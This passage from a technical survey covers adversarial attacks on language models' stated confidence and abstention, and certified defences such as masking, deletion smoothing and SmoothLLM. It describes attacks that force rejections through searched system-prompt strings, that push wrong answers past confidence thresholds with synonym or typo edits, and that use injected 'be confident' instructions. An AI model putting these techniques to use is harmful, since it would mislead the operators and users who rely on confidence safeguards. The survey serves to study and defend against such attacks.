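The main targets were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 questions from each of three sets: medical exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA). The researchers asked for confidence in four ways, from a plain request to an average over several sampled answers. They also ran some attacks on two larger models. These are averages over all question sets and ways of asking, with falls in percentage points:

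| Model and attack | Questions on which confidence fell | Average fall on those questions | Average fall on all questions | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main models, ranked synonyms | 29.3% | 18.5 | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Two main models, random word changes | 42.5% | 17.6 | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, random word changes | 32.5% | 13.2 | 4.7 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
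| GPT-4o, random word changes | 37.9% | 11.1 | 4.8 | 13.3% | 32.5% |

Successful attacks lowered confidence by almost 20 percentage points on average. A fall from 90% to 70% would make a model with an 80% threshold abstain. But most attacks failed, and Obadinma and Zhu report confidence levels, not abstentions, so the number of abstentions the attacks would cause at any given threshold is unknown.

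The results also depend on how the operator asks for confidence. The synonym attack lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on 3.5% of the TruthfulQA questions when the model gave only an answer and a confidence score, and on 44.5% when it divided its answer into steps and rated each one. With the step-by-step method, average confidence was only about 70% before the attack, so a threshold of 80% would have rejected many answers even without it.

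Averaging confidence over sampled answers makes small changes hard to interpret. When Obadinma and Zhu added random words to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the averaged confidence of Llama-3-8B changed on 73% to 91% of the questions, depending on the set. But the overall average moved by less than 1.5 points, so most of these changes were probably sampling noise.

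The researchers also searched for a string of words that lowers confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. They started with random words about uncertainty, kept the strings that lowered confidence the most, and combined and altered them over many rounds. On Llama-3-8B, the resulting strings lowered confidence by 10.3 points on average, compared with 0.3 for random words. The largest fall in a single setting was 29.5 points. On GPT-3.5, the average fall was 1.6 points. An attacker who got such a string into a service's system prompt could force rejections for every later user without altering their questions.

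### Wrong answers that keep a high confidence

The same experiments also gave evidence of accepted errors, although Obadinma and Zhu were not trying to cause them. They tested the models on film reviews from AdvGLUE, a set of texts that other researchers had altered to make language models fail. The altered reviews reduced accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%, so a threshold on stated confidence would have stopped few of the additional errors.

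Stated confidence also depended only weakly on the content of a question. As the researchers removed words one by one, starting with the most important, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the words were gone.

An attack that adds typing errors to questions for GPT-3.5 gives a rough idea of how many accepted errors this can cause. The reported percentages imply that, before the attack, the model answered 119 of 200 medical questions correctly when the prompt simply asked for an answer and a confidence score. The attack changed 74 of these correct answers but lowered confidence on only 37 of the 200 questions. If both counts refer to the same altered texts, at least 37 correct answers changed without a fall in confidence. Average confidence after the attack was still 92%, so most of these new answers would probably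 pass a threshold of 80%. But the attack typically took about 25 rounds of typing errors, which may have made some of the questions hard to understand.

Obadinma and Zhu's most striking figure, that attacks changed up to 100% of right answers, is weaker evidence. In one of the cases behind it, Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step about TruthfulQA questions, and the reported percentages are consistent with it getting only seven of 200 right. Guessing should do far better, which suggests that the experiment read or scored the answers incorrectly.

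#### Confidence as a guide for the attacker

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) used a model's stated confidence to find wrong answers more efficiently. An attacker who sees only the chosen label can't tell whether a change to the text brought the model closer to a mistake. Asking the model for its confidence provides this information, much as a classifier's output probabilities do in a black-box attack on images.

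The attack first prompted the model for several guesses, each with a confidence level from "lowest" to "highest". The attack converted these levels into points from 1 to 5, added up the points for each class, and used each class's share of the total as its probability. It then tried synonyms for up to five words and kept each replacement that lowered the probability of the current label. To count as successful, a text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original.

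The targets were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, sorted news by topic, and answered StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. The success rate is the share of originally right answers that the attack made wrong:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Best rival that sees only labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
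| Llama, news topics | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, yes or no | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral, film reviews | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral, news topics | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral, yes or no | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

The attack also needed fewer queries. On the film reviews, a successful attack on Llama took about 26 queries, compared with 83 for its closest rival.

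For this attack to work, stated confidence only has to fall as the model gets closer to changing its answer. It does not have to be a good guide to correctness. The attack succeeded most often on the yes-or-no questions, where stated confidence was only moderately better than chance at telling Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. Llama was also right on only 60% of these questions before the attack, so many of its answers were probably easy to change.

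These success rates count changed labels, not accepted errors. The attack normally stops as soon as the label changes, when the confidence in the wrong label may still be low. For one film review, Formento and colleagues let it continue. The review praised a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama correctly labelled it positive. The output column applies a threshold of 0.80:

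| Words replaced | Score for "negative" | Label | Output at τ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | positive | positive |
| 1 | 0.33 | positive | ⊥ |
| 2 | 0.78 | negative | ⊥ |
| 3 | 0.94 | negative | negative (accepted error) |
| 4 | 0.97 | negative | negative (accepted error) |
| 5 | 0.97 | negative | negative (accepted error) |

One replacement causes a rejection, and three produce a wrong prediction that is accepted. Formento and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in several examples, but they do not report how often it occurs. After three replacements, the review describes the film as "a blithely serious heed at young women", and a human reader might no longer be sure that this is praise.

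An operator who shows users a confidence score also helps attackers. Hiding the score does not prevent this if users can write their own prompts, because they can ask the model for its confidence.

### Raising confidence above the threshold

The intervention on Gemma is the clearest case of abstentions turning into accepted errors. At the strongest push towards low confidence, the coverage and accuracy figures imply wrong answers to 13.7% of all questions. At the strongest push towards high confidence, the model answered 43.1% wrongly. It answered about 60 more of every 100 questions than at the strongest push towards low confidence, and about half of these additional answers were wrong. The intervention required direct access to the model's activations, so an attacker who can only submit text would have to find words with a similar effect.

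An attacker may be able to make a language model's confidence scores less reliable by adding an instruction to the prompt. Bakman and colleagues put a short text before each question. For Llama-3-8B, the text began "Be confident in your responses" and told the model to avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, they used an automated search to find a similar text. The added text made many of the 19 confidence scores worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Scores based on token probabilities worsened most on GPT-4o-mini, while scores based on agreement between sampled answers were less affected. Ordinary typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most of the scores.

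Bakman and colleagues measured the quality of the ranking. Like the AURC, this measure does not show how many wrong answers would pass a fixed threshold. For example, if the added text raised the confidence of all answers equally, more wrong answers would pass even though the ranking stayed the same.

Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise stated confidence. They consider such attacks possible but expect them to have a smaller effect, because the models are already highly confident in most answers. This argument does not apply to answers the operator rejects, which have low confidence by definition. In another of their tests, phrases that asked the models to change how they expressed confidence caused very large shifts.

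The agreement scores held up against a prompt that was not designed to defeat them. To get a wrong answer past a rule that requires eight matching answers out of ten, an attacker has to make the model give the same wrong answer most of the time. But the sampled answers come from the same probabilities that determine the token score. If an attack raises the probability of one wrong answer to 95%, ten samples will almost always include it at least eight times, so agreement is not a separate safeguard against an attack this strong.

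If a model also accepts images, an attacker with access to its weights can use gradients to alter an image, just as they could when attacking an ordinary classifier. Formento and colleagues point out that gradient attacks on text tend to produce unnatural wording, because the attacker has to convert a continuous change back into words. With images, the attacker only has to round the pixel values. The attacker can choose a wrong answer and adjust the image to raise the probability of that answer's tokens. This applies the wrong-class objective of Stutz and colleagues to text output. In the earlier tests on CLIP, which does not write answers, even ordinary attacks on images lowered the model's uncertainty.

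## Which defences and guarantees carry over to language models

Researchers designed most of the defences in the earlier sections for images of a fixed size and a short list of labels. With a language model, an attacker can also make the input longer, and the output can be any sentence. How much of the earlier work applies depends mainly on whether the model picks its answer from a fixed list, as when it sorts news by topic or answers a multiple-choice question.

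### Counting edits instead of pixels

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of replacements, insertions and deletions of characters or words that turns one into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this distance is a metric, and Tramèr proved the detector-to-classifier theorem for any metric. So if a model answers a question correctly, and still answers correctly or abstains after any k word edits, there is a much slower model that never abstains and answers correctly after any k/2 edits.

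The slower model has to search all texts within k/2 edits of its input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word question has about two million neighbours at one edit and about two trillion at two. The reverse theorem also holds for even k, because there is always a text halfway between two texts that are k edits apart. For odd k, the theorem requires a classifier that withstands (k + 1)/2 edits.

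The theorem assumes that an altered input has the same correct answer as the original, but one edit can change "Which drugs are safe with alcohol?" into "Which drugs are unsafe with alcohol?". A model that answers both correctly then counts as failing on both under the theorem's definition, because an attacker can turn either question into the other. No model can meet the theorem's condition on such pairs.

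Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, count an altered text as an attack only if people would still give it the original label. This definition is more realistic, but Tramèr's recipe no longer works under it. Suppose the attacker misspells "safe" and the detector rejects the question. The recipe searches for a nearby question that the detector accepts, and it may find the one about unsafe drugs and return the answer to that question instead. Avoiding this would require knowing which nearby questions have the same right answer. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

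Long additions cause a different problem. An attacker who pastes 200 words in front of a 20-word question makes 200 edits, but 20 edits can turn the question into any other of the same length, so no useful model can meet the condition at k = 200. Allowing only insertions does not help, because the distance is then no longer symmetric. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out that undoing r insertions takes r deletions. The recipe would have to delete words to recover the original question, and it might delete the user's own words, a case the detector's guarantee does not cover.

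Measuring distance in larger units can make a long addition count as fewer changes. *SMSR* (2026), a defence for AI agents that store memories, randomly leaves out whole memory entries instead of single words. If distance is the number of changed entries, a poisoned entry counts as one change, however long it is.

The theorem carries over only to closed-answer tasks, because robust error requires a clear test of whether an answer is right. It is most useful for tasks in which a few words seldom decide the answer, such as sorting news stories. If a detector had 90% robust accuracy against ten replaced words, the theorem implies that some classifier would have 90% robust accuracy against five. Zeng and colleagues could guarantee the label of only somewhat more than half of news stories against five replacements. A guarantee understates a classifier's true robustness, but the gap between that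 result and 90% is large enough that any detector reported to reach 90% against ten replacements needs careful testing.

### Voting over masked texts

Zeng and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to text by hiding words instead of adding noise. Their method, RanMASK, makes many copies of a text, replaces most of the words in each copy with a mask symbol, and returns the classifier's most common label for the copies. They trained the classifier on masked texts so that it could handle the missing words.

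The guarantee follows from counting. If the same positions are masked in the original and the altered text, the two copies differ only if an altered word is still visible. For a text of h words, with s words kept and d words replaced, the share of copies that contain an altered word is

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{h-d}{s}\Big/\binom{h}{s}$$

No label can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. For a text of 20 words, the shares are:

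| Words kept | 1 word replaced | 2 words replaced | 5 words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19.5% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 25% | 44.7% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 76.3% | 98.4% |

When two words are kept and the attacker replaces two, an answer with more than 69.5% of the votes keeps its majority whatever the attacker writes. If the share in the table is 50% or more, even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. *CR-UTP* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for an attack that succeeds whenever one of its words is visible, so each word must be masked more than half of the time.

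The same bound protects texts that the classifier rejects. Suppose a wrong answer has 45% of the votes on the original text. Two replacements can raise this to at most 64.5%, which would win a simple majority but not pass a threshold of 90%. An answer that passes the threshold on the received text must have had at least 70.5% on the original, so the vote would have given the same answer there. That answer may still be wrong. An attacker can also still force rejections, because a right answer with 95% of the votes can fall to 75.5%. As with images, the operator must allow for sampling error in the vote shares.

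Masking so many words preserves accuracy only if a few words are enough to recognise the answer. According to *MaskPure* (2024), RanMASK still classified 91.1% of news stories correctly with 90% of the words masked, and the median story had a guarantee against five replacements. The table with these results also lists a guarantee against one replacement with only 40% of the words masked, which cannot follow from the bound because a replaced word is then visible in about 60% of the copies.

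Language models also need training on the altered copies. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* added noise to measurements of network traffic and asked language models to classify them. Llama-3-8B's certified accuracy on a four-class task was 20.6%, worse than guessing, and rose to 76% after fine-tuning on noisy examples.

#### Filling the gaps with synonyms

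Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, avoid fine-tuning by giving the model complete sentences. Their method has a language model pick out the most important words of the input, makes 1,000 copies in which synonyms replace some of these words, and discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group. The remaining copies vote, and the method abstains if the vote is close. With ChatGPT-3.5, it gave these average numbers of certified replacements:

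| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise (a language model fills the gaps) | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These figures are better read as estimates than as guarantees. They cover only changes to the selected words, but an attacker can change any word in the text and may alter which words the model selects. The proof limits how far the vote shares across all copies can move, but the algorithm uses the shares within the largest group, and an attack can change which copies belong to that group. The proof also assumes that hiding an altered word removes its influence, which is false if the method replaces each hidden word with one of its synonyms, because the attacker's word has different synonyms from the original.

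For maths problems, a guarantee against any single replacement also covers replacing one number with another, which usually changes the right answer. If the guarantee were valid, the model would give the old answer to the new problem.

#### Inserted and deleted words

Masking does not work against insertions because it compares texts position by position. A word added at the start of a 20-word text shifts all the others, so every position may differ. *RS-Del* (2023) solved this by deleting words at random and closing the gaps, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended the method to texts with more than two possible labels.

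Suppose the method deletes each word with probability p. If the attacker inserts r words, all of them disappear from a share $p^r$ of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original text. A right answer with a share μ of the votes therefore keeps at least $p^r\mu$. Replacing r words leaves at least $\mu-1+p^r$, and deleting r words leaves at least $1-(1-\mu)/p^r$. For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, these are the lowest possible shares:

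| Words changed | Inserted | Replaced | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 85% | 94% |
| 5 | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| 6 | 50% | 48% | 91% |
| 10 | 33% | 30% | 86% |

A guarantee against all three kinds of edit has to assume that the attacker uses only replacements, because they do the most damage. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that the guarantee is stronger if the attacker can make only one kind of edit.

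A threshold again protects rejected texts better than a majority rule does. If a wrong answer has 45% of the votes, an attacker needs at least 17 insertions or 6 replacements to get it past a 90% threshold. But no threshold helps against a long inserted passage. If an attacker inserts 100 words, only about one copy in 38,000 loses all of them, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

Huang and colleagues improved on a fixed deletion rate by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts, which usually have more words to spare. Their proof allows for the fact that an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. They tested it on RoBERTa, a text classifier much smaller than current chat models, with a deletion rate of about 90% for texts of average length:

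| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Average certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

Misclassified texts count as zero in the last column. A version that tunes the deletion rate for each range of text lengths raised the average for spam to 12.35 edits, with 96.9% accuracy. That is still only about 5% of the words in an average message. Each guarantee took 5,000 runs of the classifier, or two to four seconds per text on a powerful graphics card. It would take far longer with a large language model.

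A Lipschitz bound avoids the sampling. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computed one for edit distance, so a single run gives the certified radius. But their method covers only convolutional classifiers, an older type of network. Its verified accuracy on news topics was 38.8% at one edit and 13.9% at two.

#### Answers in free text

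*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that smoothing is defined for classification, not text generation, and usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. Smoothing takes a vote among the model's answers to these samples, which is difficult with generated text because two correct sentences rarely have the same wording.

One solution is to have a judge sort the sentences into a few classes before the vote. *SMSR* uses the verdicts "correct", "malicious" and "neither", because an attacker can exploit a vote that compares exact wording. Any guarantee then also depends on the judge, which is usually another model that reads text the attacker may have influenced.

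Another solution is to have many models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on each token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses this method against an attacker who tampers with training data. All the models have to vote on one token before any can start on the next, which is too slow for real-time answers with 500 parts. The method also does not protect against an altered question.

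Smoothing carries over only to closed-answer tasks. Refusing a harmful request and complying with it can be treated as two possible answers, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) obtains a safety guarantee by randomly deleting tokens. However, the guarantee assumes that an attacker can replace only a limited number of tokens and cannot change certain tokens, which the paper calls structural.

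### Training a language model to abstain under attack

Training a network to abstain on attacked images requires a gradient that shows how to change the input. Words have no such gradient, but a language model first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, which an attack can change slightly. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier methods that train a classifier on points between the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, using gradients to find the most harmful points. These classifiers became more robust to replaced words but often failed against attacks stronger than those used in training.

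The methods trained classifiers to give the right label, not to abstain. Extending them to abstention is simple for multiple-choice questions. If one option is "I don't know", the loss that Laidlaw and Feizi used for images, $-\log(p_y+p_a)$, can be computed from just the probability of the right option, $p_y$, and the probability of "I don't know", $p_a$.

For free text, the loss would have to add up the probabilities of every correct answer and every way of declining to answer, and nobody can list them all. Training would have to rely on a few sample sentences, and the model might learn to reproduce those sentences without learning when to use them.

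Small changes to embeddings also match real attacks poorly. Most of the changed embeddings correspond to no word, so training on them may teach the model to abstain on inputs that nobody can type. And changing the embeddings of existing words does not cover attacks that add a passage.

Training a language model to abstain on questions that an attacker has altered would probably also make it abstain needlessly on ordinary questions, just as image classifiers reject clean images. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, the network had to reject about a third of clean images to keep accepted errors under attack below 30%. There appears to be no comparable measurement for a language model trained this way, so the defence is untested.

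Tests without an attacker suggest that the training would not be easy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions about legal rulings, some of which had no correct option. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a ruling on 60% of the questions that had no correct option, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. A confidence threshold of 0.90 removed many of these wrong picks, but finding a suitable threshold requires labelled examples.

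In the same paper, researchers trained a small legal language model to match a better-calibrated model's probabilities as well as the right answers. Its calibration error on the original questions fell by half. On the version that allowed abstention, it abstained more often but was no more accurate. Anyone who trains a language model to abstain under attack would therefore need to report how often it abstains on unaltered questions that it could answer correctly.

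### Comparing several answers

An operator can also ask a question several times and accept the answer only if most of the replies agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this rule with an adjustable threshold in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*. A strict threshold made the accepted answers much more trustworthy and reduced their number only modestly. These results concern ordinary errors, which often vary from one sample to the next, but a question altered by an attacker can produce the same error every time.

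Obadinma and Zhu attacked methods including averaging over repeated samples, and concluded that common defences were "largely ineffective or counterproductive". But their attacks aimed to lower stated confidence, not to produce the same wrong answer in most samples.

#### Changing the question before each answer

Rewording the question each time can remove an attack that depends on exact wording. SmoothLLM applies this idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with a harmful request. It changes random characters in each of N copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its guarantee. If a randomly changed copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

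$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

More copies help only if the attack usually fails on a changed copy. If the chance of that failure is α = 0.7, the defence succeeds 92% of the time with 11 copies and almost always with 101. If α = 0.4, its success rate falls from 25% with 11 copies to about 2% with 101.

To obtain α, the guarantee assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to succeed on a small share ε of copies with at least k such changes. If every copy has that many changes, α is at least 1 − ε. But ε depends on the attack, so the operator can measure it only for known attacks. An adaptive attacker can raise ε by searching for text that still works after random changes. The masking guarantee of Zeng and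 colleagues needs no assumption about how often attacks survive random changes, because it limits only the number of words the attacker replaces.

Tests with standard attacks give limited reassurance. Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT on Vicuna, an open language model, against two existing attacks with default settings. The stronger attack succeeded on 29.8% of news stories and 41.3% of film reviews, compared with 47.1% and 52.3% against RanMASK. Neither attack was designed to push a wrong answer past a stricter voting threshold.

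Such tests can also make a vote look more robust than it is. Huang and colleagues limited each attack to 3,000 queries and two hours per text, and counted an attack that ran out of time as a success for the defence. They say the limits were necessary to keep the computation manageable, since every query to a voting classifier requires many runs. An attacker with more time or queries might succeed where these attacks stopped.

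#### Why paraphrases have no similar guarantee

A paraphrase preserves meaning better than random masking does, so a model should answer more paraphrased copies correctly than masked ones. But the paraphrasing model reads the whole attacked text, so an altered word can influence every version it writes. In the masking formula, this corresponds to Δ = 1, which leaves no guarantee. The attacker may also add an instruction that the paraphrasing model follows or carries into each version.

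A paraphrase can also undo an attack, for example by correcting a misspelling, so low agreement between the answers to different paraphrases may still be a useful warning sign. However, this defence appears to be untested for models that can abstain when the attacker knows the paraphrasing method and the required level of agreement. A proper test would let the attacker optimise one question so that most of its paraphrases produce the same wrong answer. It would also count forced rejections, because an attacker can stop the model from answering by making the answers disagree.
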